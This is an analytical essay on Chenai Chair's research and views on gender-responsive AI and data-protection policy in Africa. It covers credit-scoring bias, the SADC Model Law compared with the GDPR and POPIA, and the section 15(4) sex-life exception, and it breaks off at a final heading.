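# Chenai Chair's views on gender-aware AI policy and governance in Africa

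## Who Chenai Chair is and the African AI policy she addresses

Chenai Chair trained as a sociologist and has worked on gender and digital policy in Africa since the mid-2010s. She argues that African AI policy should start from the continent's existing inequalities of gender, sexuality, race and class, because laws and systems that ignore these inequalities tend to repeat them. She also argues that rules modeled on another region's often miss them.

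*Gendered digital inequalities*, Chair's book chapter on AI and the law in southern Africa, begins with the gender gap in internet use. She cites 2019 figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, showing that 37 per cent of men in Africa used the internet, compared with 20 per cent of women. She writes that women and "gender-diverse people" (her term for people whose gender identity or expression falls outside the norm of man or woman) already bear the brunt of inequality, including online. She therefore wants policymakers to consider gender at every stage of an AI system, from the first idea to the safeguards around the finished product.

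### From mobile phones to data rights

Chair's interest in technology began with phones. For her master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Mobile phones for development* (Chair, 2014), she studied five women who ran small informal businesses in the city's townships: two hairdressers, two sellers of cooked meat and the owner of a shebeen, an informal bar. She did the fieldwork in Khayelitsha, one of South Africa's largest townships, and in nearby Philippi, according to her short article for a labour magazine, *Using mobile phones for business* (Chair, 2014).

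Development researchers were then arguing that information technology could improve poor people's lives. Chair examined this idea by asking what a woman needs before a phone can help her business. She listed four resources: a handset with the right functions, useful information online, the skills to find and use it, and a network of people who trust her. All five women had phones and valued them highly. One could now ring the customers who owed her money instead of walking from house to house. But the women with basic handsets missed the Facebook and WhatsApp exchanges that the others used as a notice board. All five were on one of the country's most expensive networks. They dealt in cash in high-crime areas, and none used mobile money. Because none of them kept business records, Chair could not measure whether the phones had made them better off. She concluded that "the effective use of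 technology is embedded within a particular social context".

In TechCabal's 2025 profile, *For sociologist, Chenai Chair, tech isn't just tech*, she recalled that even when women bought their own phones, men in the household often dictated how they used them. "Technology is never just about the gadget," she said. On this view, social norms decide what a device does for its owner. In 2014 she had emphasised handsets, prices and crime, and neither the article nor the thesis abstract mentions control by men. Five interviews can show how a norm limits a woman's use of her phone, but not how often this happens.

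By the time the article came out, Chair was an intern at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy research organisation, where she collected data on mobile prices and mapped internet use. She stayed on as a researcher and later, according to A+ Alliance's *Chenai Chair*, as communication and evaluations manager. Her author page at the feminist site GenderIT, *Chenai Chair*, lists projects in South Africa, Zambia, Rwanda, Ghana and Kenya on young people's internet use, gendered barriers to access and internet governance. In an interview with the Association for Progressive Communications about taking part in the Africa Gender and Internet Governance Exchange, she said she hoped to use the African School on Internet Governance and the Internet Governance Forum to show why decisions should rest on African research.

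From Research ICT Africa she moved to the World Wide Web Foundation, the advocacy group that Tim Berners-Lee co-founded, as research manager for gender and digital rights. While there she also held a Mozilla fellowship in 2019/2020, and with it her subject widened from access to data and AI. South Africa's government was then promoting automation and machine learning as a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" that would bring growth and jobs. Chair, in *Reframing South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution (4thIR) conversation for data rights*, objected that this framing left inequality out, and that "not all are equal in the eyes of AI". She set herself three questions for the fellowship:

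- What privacy and data protection problems does AI raise, seen from a feminist perspective?
- What would a data protection law that takes gender into account contain, and would African templates or European rules carry more weight in shaping it?
- How can civil society get the public to engage with data rights?

The fellowship produced the November 2020 study *My Data Rights*, and the website for that research grew into an organisation of the same name. In her Creative Commons profile, *Chenai Chair*, Chair describes it as a project for understanding data and digital technology from a feminist perspective. It kept publishing after the fellowship research. For *Where my data at?*, for example, Chair and Mhaka (2022) worked with African feminists to imagine how people might resist data processing. One participant wanted app makers to write their data terms in language users can follow and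 to stop collecting consent from people who have not read the fine print. TechCabal reported that by 2025 My Data Rights was gathering open resources on technology and society and preparing new leaders to take over from its founder.

Chair later joined Mozilla's staff as a senior program officer. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Chenai Chair*, she coordinated the Africa Mradi, which supported innovators in East and Southern Africa, and led the East African work of Common Voice, Mozilla's project for collecting recorded speech from volunteers. Chair, who now helps distribute funding for African projects, told TechCabal that years of persuading funders to see value in such projects had worn her down.

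### The Masakhane African Languages Hub

Chair directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a programme that funds and coordinates AI work in African languages. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) still named her as director in August 2026. In late 2025, the hub listed her as a member of Creative Commons' advisory council and of the board of Pollicy, a feminist technology group in Uganda.

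Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a pan-African community of language researchers that began in 2019, when datasets for African languages hardly existed. The Hub belongs to the community's legal body, the Masakhane Research Foundation. It is funded by the Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft, and Canadian and British public funders. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) entry lists a single grant of just under $5 million over 40 months.

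Her case for the work starts with safety. AI systems that do well in English often do much worse in African languages. In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) argues that if a clinic relies on a tool that gives sound guidance in English but misleading guidance in ChiShona or Hausa, its patients receive care to "unequal standards". She attributes the gap to scarce training data, limited computing power, models that reason through translation, and inefficient tokenisation, the splitting of text into units a model can process. Even modest amounts of good data help. The Hub aims for 500 hours of recorded speech in each of 50 languages, which she estimates is enough to train a speech recogniser that gets about one word in ten wrong. It also aims for tests of model performance in up to 100 languages.

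The Hub addresses gender through Project ECHO, which is meant to support four AI tools for women's livelihoods and low-risk health needs. Chair expects at least 20,000 women to benefit by the end of the project. As of April 2026, there were no results to compare with that target.

The largest recent awards came through LINGUA Africa, an open call that offered up to $250,000 per project. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says it leads the initiative, working with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* describes it as a joint launch by all four, so the grants come from the Hub and its partners together. The call drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, and the partners announced 26 awards in Lagos in August 2026. Some of the projects deal directly with women's needs. The Women Lawyers Association of Malawi is building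 a tool in Chichewa to help women and girls get access to justice, and Makerere University in Uganda is collecting speech on maternal and child health in five languages.

Chair is wary of the rush of interest that makes such funding possible. In *Linguistic Diversity*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations, Chair (2026) recalled being "laughed out of rooms" for raising African languages before the Covid pandemic. The subject is fashionable now that companies see a market, and her advice is to "follow the money". That advice also applies to the Hub, because two of its funders are arms of Google and Microsoft.

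Chair worries about language data because "language is also personal identity". A state or company that can process a language can listen to the people who speak it, and some governments still lack adequate data protection law. Choosing which languages to digitise first can also worsen political tensions within a country. She therefore wants communities to take part by consent and to be free to refuse. She has seen younger speakers keen to record a language because it connects them to family, while their elders answered "absolutely not". When a community declines, she says, the project must record the refusal, and "you have to acknowledge that it's not going to happen".

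It is harder to decide who can consent on behalf of a language. "I don't have the answer," Chair says. She suggests involving state-recognised language councils and asking each community how it prefers to decide. In practice, a team often needs approval from the chief or village headman, and she notes in the same interview that patriarchal norms may keep women away from the places where teams collect data. A headman's approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the women consent, a problem Chair leaves open.

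### Which African AI policies bind anyone

African governments use several kinds of instrument to steer AI, and most of them create no legal duties.

| Instrument | What it is | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy | A common plan for the Union's 55 member states | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | No one directly; governments choose whether to act on it |
| National AI strategy | A government's plan for developing, using and governing AI | Kenya's strategy for 2025–2030 | Usually no one |
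| Regional model law | A template for national statutes | SADC Model Law on data protection (2012) | No one, until a country passes its own version |
| Data protection act | A statute on how organisations may collect, use, store and share information about people | South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, or POPIA (2013) | The organisations that handle the information |

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Its effect depends on member states, which the foreword to the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) urges to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy", that is, to turn it into national measures. The Union usually works this way on technology. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) reviewed 99 of its documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found mostly broad digital policies and communiqués, with non-binding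 mandates and fragmented coordination. The Union can also make treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. One is the Malabo Convention of 2014, on cyber security and personal data, which Chair named in her fellowship questions as a possible guide for national law.

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* counts seventeen African states that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026, just under a third of the African Union's members. Mauritius was first, in 2018. The number is approximate because the OECD lists Lesotho both as an adopter and as a country still developing its policy. South Africa, the country Chair has studied most closely, was also still developing its own. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, had earlier counted fifteen national documents. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* explains that twelve of these were strategies, which set a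 direction and a road map, and three were policies, which usually give more specific guidance.

According to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), only a few African governments have backed their AI strategies with multi-year budgets, and most strategies lack indicators to track progress. Many governments write about ethics in these documents but rarely turn the language into binding rules.

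The model law belongs to the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 16 states. SADC ministers for telecommunications and related fields adopted it in Mauritius in November 2012 as a starting point for national drafters. The drafting had EU support and drew on early versions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In her 2021 Heinrich Böll Stiftung paper, *Does data protection safeguard against gender-based risks in Southern Africa?*, Chair counted seven SADC countries with data protection laws at some stage of implementation. Zimbabwe's law covered only the public sector.

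Tech Labari counted 35 African countries with data protection laws in 2025, but few had rules specific to AI. The OECD advises governments to look first at their existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity, and to strengthen enforcement before drafting new AI laws. This helps explain why Chair, whose concern is AI, has spent so much effort on data protection acts. In most African countries, they are among the few laws that might impose a duty toward a person harmed by an automated decision. That person may not be able to enforce the duty, however, because few of the regulators have the technical capacity to audit an algorithm.

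## What she means by gender-aware AI policy, and the studies behind it

Chair usually calls the policy she wants "gender-responsive". At the end of *Gendered digital inequalities*, she defines it as policy whose design and implementation reflect "the gendered realities of the society we live in", so that the rush toward digital development does not repeat existing injustices. Lawmakers therefore have to know how women, men and gender-diverse people live, and to check what a policy does once it is in force.

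### Neutral, inclusive and transformative policy

Chair describes her approach as "challenging neutral approaches to law and technology". A gender-neutral rule applies the same criteria to everyone, without considering gender. If women start with less property and a shorter credit record, a lender that uses such a rule will reject women more often. Many lenders nevertheless regard leaving gender out as the fair way to build an AI system. Tausi Africa, a Tanzanian company, runs a credit-scoring platform called Manka. Its director, Said Baadel, said in African Business' *Banks and fintechs drive surge in AI-approved loans* (2025): "Our AI doesn't use metadata like gender or race."

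Gender-inclusive drafting concerns the people whom a law's wording acknowledges. Chair's example is South Africa's data protection act, POPIA, which refers to a person as "he" or "she". Replacing these pronouns would not change how a bank scores its customers, but she calls them discriminatory toward people who identify as neither. The Mozilla Foundation listed the act's "gender exclusionary language" among the gaps she had found. She contrasts POPIA with the country's Cybercrimes Bill, for which the parliamentary committee reviewing it agreed in 2020 to adopt non-binary language. Chair sees this as a move from gender-neutral to gender-inclusive drafting, though the committee itself gave "gender-neutrality" as one of its reasons for the change.

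Gender-transformative policy aims to change unequal gender relations as well as take account of them. Chair uses the term in her chapter's title but never defines it. She asks what a gender-responsive law would need to contain to "ensure gender transformative law and practice", so she seems to treat responsive law as a step toward transformation. For example, a lender might mark women down because their families register houses and land in men's names. A responsive rule would make the lender look for that effect and correct it, while a transformative policy would also try to change who owns the property. Most of Chair's specific proposals, such as audits that consider gender, are gender-responsive.

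### The feminist framework

Chair combined several schools of thought because she found little earlier work of this kind in the region. The first is data feminism, which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out in a 2020 book as an approach to data based on direct experience and intersectional feminist thought. Its seven principles are to examine power, challenge power, rethink binaries, embrace pluralism, consider context, make labour visible, and value knowledge that comes from emotion and the body. Chair applies the principle of rethinking binaries when she asks lawmakers to define the privacy harms that intersex and transgender people face. She consulted activists as well as lawyers and engineers because of the principle of pluralism. In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), D'Ignazio and Klein apply the framework to AI and value intersectional theories of power for connecting personal experience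 with larger structures.

Chair takes her standard for privacy from the Feminist Principles of the Internet, which activists began drafting at a meeting in Malaysia in 2014. The principles call for full control over one's personal data, the right to be anonymous, and consent built into the design of platforms. Under this standard, a company that stores data securely may still have done wrong if its users had no real chance to refuse its collection. Chair adds the idea of data justice, which means examining the social conditions of the people a data system affects before examining the system itself.

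Chair takes intersectionality from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. This is the idea that gender, race, class, sexuality and place combine, so that people of the same gender can face different harms. She takes the four "domains of power" in which this happens from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. As Chair summarises them, the structural domain is the design and focus of the law, the disciplinary domain is the way things are done, the hegemonic domain is the norms that drive a space, and the interpersonal domain is how people relate to one another.

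### A loan application in a township

Chair does not apply the four domains to a specific case, but one of her survey respondents suggested one. Writing about AI in banking, the respondent predicted that "Black women will thus stand no chance when applying for loans", and expected lenders' systems to use location to exclude people living in townships and informal settlements. In such a case, an algorithm might score a loan application from a Black woman who sells cooked meat in Khayelitsha.

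In the structural domain, she has some legal protection. POPIA restricts decisions that rest solely on an automated profile of a person, including a profile of her creditworthiness. According to *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide for CGAP, a financial inclusion group housed at the World Bank, South Africa's National Credit Act also prohibits or strongly discourages lenders from using gender to assess credit. This stops a lender from marking her down for being a woman, but it may also stop the lender from using her gender to correct a model that underrates women.

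The disciplinary domain covers the lender's routine. The lender's model has been trained on records of earlier borrowers, and Chair and Mhaka warn that a model trained on records from a discriminatory period may class Black women as high risk. The model may also give points for a house or car in the applicant's name, which women in many countries are less likely to have. If the applicant trades in cash and keeps no accounts, like the women in Chair's 2014 thesis, the lender will have little evidence in her favour.

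The hegemonic domain includes the beliefs that make this routine look reasonable: that a computer is objective, that a township address is a sign of risk, and that family property should be in a man's name. The interpersonal domain includes the partner who controls her phone use, which leaves her with a smaller digital record, and the loan officer who accepts the score without asking about her business. Deleting gender from the model would remove one input and leave almost all of this in place.

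Caire and Fernandez Vidal tested an alternative with loan data from two African banks. They report that, across more than a hundred lenders they have worked with, men very rarely had a better record of repaying on time than women. They infer that lenders hold women to a higher standard, because if lenders assessed both equally accurately, the women and men they approved should be equally risky. That doesn't quite follow, because even with the same cut-off for everybody, women would repay better on average if more of them were well above it.

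The banks' results don't depend on that inference. AB Bank Zambia added gender to its scorecard for small loans, and more women received credit without the bank taking on more risk than it already accepted. For TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa, the results were modelled. *Gender intentional credit scoring*, Altiorem's summary of the guide, reports that the best strategy was separate scorecards for women and men, which raised women's approvals by 9 percentage points and total lending by about 4 per cent in the model. This is good evidence that ignoring gender can lead banks to refuse women loans they would have repaid. But it compares women with men, so it cannot show how a Black woman in Khayelitsha fares against a white woman in a Cape Town suburb.

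### My Data Rights

Chair had no such data when she began her fellowship research. She spent a year collecting examples of gendered harm from AI, and writes that most of those she found came from Europe and America. Her table of harms includes:

- airport body scanners that treat people whose bodies do not fit the norm as possible threats
- fake pornographic videos, which mostly target women
- anti-LGBTQI+ advertisements on LGBTQI+ platforms
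- digital assistants with female voices that reinforce stereotypes
- image software that misidentified famous Black women, among them Michelle Obama and Serena Williams
- advertising systems that showed better-paid jobs to men

The table also covers surveillance, where she argues that each category of interest a person belongs to multiplies their risk of becoming a target.

To find out what form such harms might take in South Africa, Chair interviewed ten people from technical, academic and legal fields who had worked on gender, privacy and data protection. She also surveyed 25 activists for gender and sexual justice, whom she found by snowball sampling, in which participants refer the researcher to others. The activists worked with women and girls, LGBTIQ people, sex workers, migrants and people with disabilities, among others, and each responded to five scenarios.

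| Scenario | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Companies or the state collect and process personal data | 24 of 25 worried about who has access, 22 about how the data will be used, and 21 about where it is stored and processed |
| Monitoring of online activity leads to targeted advertising | All knew about it |
| Algorithms discriminate, for example by showing better-paid jobs to men | Half knew about it; 18 of 25 were concerned about privacy and data protection; 22 thought it important for South Africa |
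| Surveillance cameras and facial recognition spread | 73 per cent found it relevant; 20 feared for privacy; 16 saw a use against crime |
| A privacy breach exposes someone's sexual orientation, or location data leads an abuser to a victim | All knew about it; 90 per cent were concerned about their privacy; 24 of 25 wanted to know how to address it |

Chair reports the figures as 73 and 90 per cent, but neither corresponds to a whole number of people out of 25. Perhaps some respondents skipped those questions, though she gives no other number of respondents.

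The reasons for these worries are clearer in the written comments than in the totals. One activist used social media to reach people seeking abortions, whom she helped, so a leak could expose her clients to stigma. Others said women who searched online for abortion services seemed to end up with illegal providers. People who worked on gender and sexuality received advertisements and spam that amounted to harassment, and several feared that if advertisers could locate them, their opponents could too. Five respondents named racial and gender discrimination in financial services as a major concern.

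Respondents had mixed opinions about cameras. If all 25 answered, at least 11 both feared for their privacy and thought cameras could help against crime. South Africa has very high levels of violence against women, so an activist has reason to want a camera on her street. She may also fear that whoever watches the footage will treat Black people in wealthy areas as criminals, a concern that came up repeatedly in the replies.

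The sample limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Chair chose people who already worked on gender justice, and snowball sampling tends to recruit people who know one another and may think alike. She also described each harm before asking about it. Only half the respondents had known about discriminatory algorithms, yet 22 judged the problem important for South Africa. This shows that informed activists found the scenario plausible there. The survey didn't require evidence that it had happened, and Chair presents the results as "perceived concerns".

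### Why profiling can escape the law

Chair's most important legal argument is that a company can comply with data protection law and still infer what the law is meant to keep private. The law generally covers information about an identifiable person, and gives extra protection to sensitive categories such as health or sex life. A company can stay within both limits by removing names, combining the records of thousands of people, and finding patterns in ordinary details such as purchases, searches and locations. From these patterns an algorithm may work out a person's gender or sex life, and the company can then treat her according to the group the algorithm has placed her in.

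Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) provide technical evidence for this argument in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*. They audited a widely used set of credit records from Taiwan and found that the "non-sensitive" variables could still be used to predict gender after they had removed gender and applied standard fairness corrections. Their data don't show how large the effect would be in an African bank, but wherever men and women earn, spend and borrow differently, other variables will be correlated with gender. So Manka's decision to leave gender out does not by itself show that its scores are fair to women.

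Chair goes too far when she writes that AI data sets "are built up of non-identifiable data". Many lenders train their models on customer records, and once a model scores a named applicant, the score is information about her. Chair acknowledges that POPIA's rule on automated profiles is important here. Her argument is much stronger for advertising. A woman who is never shown the advert for a better-paid job has no decision to challenge and probably doesn't know that an algorithm sorted her, so a right to object to the use of her data is of little help.

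### Being counted and being watched

My Data Rights dealt mainly with organisations that know too much about people, while Chair's next large study addressed how governments and companies often know too little about women. Iyer, Chair and Achieng (2021) asked how African feminist movements collect, share and use data in *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. They identified more than 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, held 20 interviews in English, French and Portuguese, and then ran four online focus groups. Participants came from 20 countries.

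The report distinguishes three kinds of data that policymakers often treat as one. Sex-disaggregated data gives separate figures for men and women. Gender data also accounts for the stereotypes and social conditions that distort those figures. To produce feminist data, researchers also look for the causes of inequality and treat participants as co-producers of knowledge. Even sex-disaggregated data is scarce. A 2019 study of 15 African countries, cited in the report, found it for only 52 per cent of the relevant indicators. One focus group participant complained that telecom companies record each customer's gender when they register a SIM card, but tell activists who ask for the figures that they have none.

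For some groups, a lack of data is a political problem. A respondent from a trans movement said its members needed data in order to "be counted or be accepted in society". But the same records can help a hostile government or neighbour find them. The study uses D'Ignazio and Klein's term for this dilemma, the "paradox of exposure". It lists ten obstacles to using data, including weak technical skills, officials and companies that withhold information, and donors who demand statistics but rarely fund research. Every movement interviewed used social media, and participants complained that platforms quietly hid posts about sexuality or racism.

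Pollicy, which carried out the research, acknowledges that Facebook commissioned and supported it. This may explain the focus on data that social media companies could share. The published research still contains sharp criticism of the platforms, including one participant's doubt that such companies should collect data on Black women's behalf at all.

In *Where my data at?* (2022), Chair and Mhaka returned to what individuals know about their data and what they can control. They surveyed 64 self-identified African feminists in 14 countries, some of them in the diaspora. They then worked with ten participants from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, having hoped for four per country before some dropped out. The participants kept diaries of a day online, searched for their own names, and discussed what they had found, including articles they had never agreed to appear in and accounts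 they had forgotten. One compared using online services to "consent by force". Many relied on particular platforms for work or activism and often did not feel free to reject the terms.

In the survey, 86 per cent knew that abusers can use personal data to commit online violence, for example by publishing someone's private details. Only 56 per cent were fully aware that gender and sexuality can affect access to services such as health care through the data that providers use. Half of the activists in My Data Rights had not known about discriminatory algorithms. The two surveys asked different questions of small, selected groups, so they cannot establish a general pattern. Still, it makes sense that people are more likely to notice a threatening message than a score they are never shown. If even committed feminists miss this kind of harm, a regulator that waits for complaints will probably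 miss it too.

### African evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chair asked for research documenting these harms in African settings, and there is now somewhat more of it. The most useful collection is CIPIT's *Data Curation and AI*, a 2026 review from Strathmore University in Kenya that draws on *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. It cites a 2025 audit in which Simon Suwanzy Dzreke and Semefa Elikplim Dzreke tested credit-scoring models associated with African lending markets. They created pairs of fictional small businesses with equivalent finances and varied details that tend to differ by gender, such as the sector, the owner's networks and the description of the leadership. The models approved the female-coded businesses 37.2 percentage points less often.

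The audit is close to the test needed to check Chair's argument, because the models penalised signs of gender when the finances were the same. But the applicants were invented, so the audit doesn't show how many African women have lost loans this way.

The review's other evidence is less direct. In Nigeria, a 2021 conference panel reported that eight million fewer women than men held a national identification number, and World Bank researchers found that childcare, travel costs and sometimes the need for permission kept women from registering. Fewer women than men could therefore use a digital service that requires the number, even if its software worked well. CIPIT also reports high rates of online violence against women in several African countries, but says these figures do not show that AI caused the harm. It suggests that moderation systems may miss abuse in African languages because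 developers have too few examples to train them on.

Other writers still rely on the kind of evidence that Chair found unsatisfactory in 2020. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) illustrates gender bias with an American test of facial analysis software and describes its example of Black South African women refused loans as "anecdotal". *Alignment Debt* (2025) found relatively few empirical studies of the burdens that poorly suited AI places on African users. Polity's *South Africa's privacy laws are evolving* (2026) says that South African privacy research may overlook vulnerable communities, and that policies based on it may therefore overlook them too.

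## Why she says data protection rules modelled on Europe's fall short

In *Shaping the Future of Multilateralism* (2021), her paper for the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, Chair compares the GDPR with the SADC Model Law and argues that both leave gaps that endanger women and gender-diverse people. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Europe spread its privacy norms to Africa through trade and through funding for new laws.
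2. African governments then wrote data protection laws to match the GDPR more than to meet local needs.
3. The harm that follows from a loss of privacy depends on who a person is and where she lives.
4. Laws that merely match Europe's therefore leave women and gender-diverse people exposed.

### How European rules reached southern Africa

Europe is Africa's largest trading partner, and the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that sell to people inside it or track their behaviour. The regulation also makes it harder to send personal data to countries whose laws the EU has not judged adequate. An African call centre with European clients therefore has a reason to want a similar law at home, and African governments have an incentive to pass one, though the GDPR doesn't require them to.

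In 2008 the European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched a European-funded project called Support for Harmonization of the ICT Policies in Sub-Saharan Africa, which the African Union chaired. In southern Africa, consultants to the SADC secretariat worked with the region's communications regulators on the Model Law. The project also supported the drafting of national laws, including in Zimbabwe, where ITU (2013) published an overview of the data protection bill. According to the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), the Model Law has informed most data protection laws in the region.

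The Model Law, however, came four years before the GDPR, so it is not a copy of it. Its drafters drew on early versions of the GDPR, but much of the wording looks older. ITU's *Southern African Development Community (SADC) Model Law on Data Protection* (2011), a draft of the text, refers to purposes set by "an act, decree or ordinance". The *Belgian law of 8 December 1992 on Privacy Protection* (1992) has almost the same phrase. Its terms have precise meanings in Belgium, where a law covers the whole country, a decree part of it, and an ordinance the Brussels region. Several exceptions in the draft's rules on sensitive data also follow the Belgian text closely.

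Chair has less evidence that governments neglected local needs, and at least one national law departs from the European pattern. The GDPR gives extra protection to a fixed list of data types, whereas Zambia's *Data Protection Act, 2021* defines sensitive data as data that "by its nature may be used to suppress" a person's fundamental rights and freedoms, and then gives examples. A regulator could use that definition to protect a record of someone's movements or purchases if the record would expose that person to persecution.

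Chair's count of SADC data protection laws is also out of date. She listed Zambia's legislation as pending in July 2021, but the act dates from March of that year. MISA found that at least 12 of the 16 member states had a data protection law by 2023, compared with the seven in Chair's paper. Namibia and Malawi were among those without one, but Malawi passed an act in 2024.

### What the three laws protect

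The GDPR, the Model Law and South Africa's POPIA all give some kinds of data extra protection. An organisation generally needs the person's consent, or must qualify for one of a list of exceptions, before it may process such data.

| | GDPR | SADC Model Law | POPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No extra protection | Extra protection if an organisation processes it for what it reveals | Counts as personal information, with no extra protection |
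| Sex life | Extra protection | Extra protection | Extra protection |
| Sexual orientation | Extra protection | Not named | Named as personal information, but not in the list that gets extra protection |
| Fully automated decisions | Restricted by Article 22 | Covered by section 36 | Restricted by section 71 |

The Model Law gives gender more protection than the GDPR does. Chair welcomes this because it acknowledges that organisations can use data about gender to discriminate. She says leaving gender out of the GDPR ignores how it shapes people's experience of privacy. She gives the example of women who were stalked after leaving their contact details for Covid-19 tracing. But none of the three laws treats a phone number as sensitive data, and all of them already limit the use of data for a new purpose. Those women needed a safer way to leave their details and a regulator that would act on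 a complaint.

Like South Africa's credit law, extra protection for gender would also restrain lenders who use gender to help women, as AB Bank Zambia did, along with those who give women lower scores. A lender that puts gender into a credit score processes it for what it reveals, so under the Model Law the lender would need the borrower's written consent or an exception.

Chair objects that the Model Law, an ITU draft, recognises only men and women. But the text only lists "the gender" without defining it, so a national legislature could define the term to include or exclude non-binary people. The GDPR is safer on sexual orientation, because a regulator could read "sex life" in the Model Law narrowly, as covering what people do but not whom they are attracted to.

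Chair's comparison of three laws in *Gendered digital inequalities* is mistaken about automated decisions. It leaves the Model Law's entry blank, as if the law had no rule on them, but section 36 covers decisions based purely on automatic processing. The three laws are closer here than she suggests. They also share a weakness, because if a loan officer approves whatever the model recommends, the lender can argue that a person made the decision.

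### Section 15(4)

Chair's most serious charge concerns one clause of the Model Law. Section 15 prohibits the processing of data about a person's sex life and then lists exceptions. Subsection 4 creates one for organisations that work with people "whose sexual conduct can be qualified as an offence". In the ITU draft, such an organisation may process data about these people's sex lives on the following conditions:

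- Its founding documents make the "evaluation, guidance and treatment" of such people its chief purpose.
- The competent public body recognises and subsidises it for that purpose.
- It processes sex-life data only about the people it evaluates, guides or treats.
- The public body gives it a specific authorisation, after hearing the data protection authority, and sets the duration, supervision and reporting.

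The clause doesn't require the person's consent, and each country's criminal law defines what counts as an offence. If a country punishes sex between men and its government funds a clinic that tries to turn gay men straight, the clinic could qualify under the clause and keep files on its patients' sex lives. Chair points out that the Model Law never explains "guidance and treatment". She fears the same for sex workers and for people whose intimate pictures someone else has published. In Malawi, Zambia and Lesotho, she writes, prosecutors may treat possessing or distributing nude images as obscenity, so a woman whose former partner spreads her pictures could be charged herself.

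The number of people the clause could endanger depends on criminal laws, which have been changing. In 2021 Chair named Namibia, Eswatini, Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe as SADC states that criminalised certain sex acts to suppress particular groups. She did not mention Zambia, whose penal code also punishes gay sex. The Supreme Court of Mauritius struck down that country's ban on gay sex in 2023. Namibia's High Court did the same in 2024, but the government appealed. Malawi's Constitutional Court upheld its country's ban in 2024.

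Chair sometimes overstates what the clause permits. In her chapter, she says it applies to behaviour "deemed harmful to society" and complains that the Model Law does not define harm, but the test in the clause is whether the conduct is an offence. Neither of her accounts mentions the individual authorisation, although this would be a weak safeguard if the government granting it also prosecutes gay men. To illustrate the danger, she cites a website used by sex workers that US federal authorities seized in 2014, but section 15(4) gives no one the power to seize anything. Police records would come under section 18, which lets public bodies process data about suspicions and prosecutions when their duties require it. A government that deleted section 15(4) but kept its law against gay sex would leave those records in place. Chair names no country that has enacted the clause and no person it has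 harmed. The Model Law is not binding, so the danger arises only where a legislature copies the wording.

She attributes that wording to "regional stakeholder consultations and negotiations", but Article 6 of the Belgian law has nearly the same clause. It permits associations to process data for the "evaluation, support and treatment" of people whose sexual conduct may be a criminal offence, and it requires a specific authorisation from the King. The Model Law replaces the King with the "competent public body". A grammatical slip that Chair marks with "(sic)" also makes sense if the clause was adapted from the Belgian one. In the Belgian version, the state recognises and subsidises the association, but the corresponding phrase in the Model Law begins "who has been recognized", as if it described the patients. If the wording did come from the regional consultations, it would be awkward for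 her argument, because southern African negotiators would have written the most dangerous passage in the Model Law.

The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, so the clause very probably came from Belgium. Sex between consenting gay adults was not a crime there, and an association of this kind would have treated people who had committed rape or child abuse. In a country that prosecutes gay men, the same sentence covers them too. This illustrates Chair's third premise, that wording which protects people in one place can endanger them in another, better than any example she gives.

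Chair's account of the negotiations still matters because the clause survived a regional review. The draft's preamble says data protection rules should take account of "social and religious customs", which in some countries are hostile to gay people. Consultation would have helped only if the people at risk had taken part. By 2021, almost nine years after ministers adopted the Model Law, Chair had found no gender analysis of it.

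### Consent and social grants

The GDPR and the Model Law both let an organisation process sensitive data if the person consents. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the Model Law also requires it in writing. Chair objects that these rules assume the person can refuse. She draws on feminist work about sexual consent, which holds that consent must be mutual, sincere, open to change and given between people with equal power. Someone who depends on the organisation asking for her data may not believe she can say no.

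Her example is South Africa's social grants. The state's social security agency, SASSA, paid a private contractor, Cash Paymaster Services, to distribute them. Someone who needed a grant to feed her children had to hand over her personal data to get it. Companies linked to the contractor then sold recipients loans, airtime and insurance, and deducted the payments from their grants. Chair doesn't explain how the case relates to gender, but nearly all the adults who collect South Africa's child support grant are women.

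South Africa's Constitutional Court came close to Chair's view of consent in 2017, in a case brought by the human rights organisation Black Sash. It ordered that social grant recipients' data remain private and barred anyone from inviting them to "opt in" to sharing their confidential information for marketing. The court banned such invitations instead of requiring a clearer consent form, so it treated recipients' consent as unreliable.

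The two laws do more to address the limits of consent than Chair suggests. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. The ITU draft lets people withdraw consent at any time, free of charge and without giving a reason, which partly provides the continuing consent she asks for. It also allows the data protection authority to name cases in which even written consent is not enough, but does not tell the authority to consider whether the person was in a position to refuse.

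Better consent rules would not have solved the problem in the grants case. The draft lets an agency process sensitive data without consent when social security law requires it, which is reasonable because the state can't pay a grant to somebody it can't identify. The recipient's protection comes from a ban on using her data for anything else. Section 13 of the Model Law contains such a ban, forbidding further processing incompatible with the original purpose. Chair is right that a recipient's agreement is weak evidence of what she wants. But the remedy is to make some uses illegal whether or not she agrees, and laws in the European tradition already provide the means to do that.

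### Whether to copy

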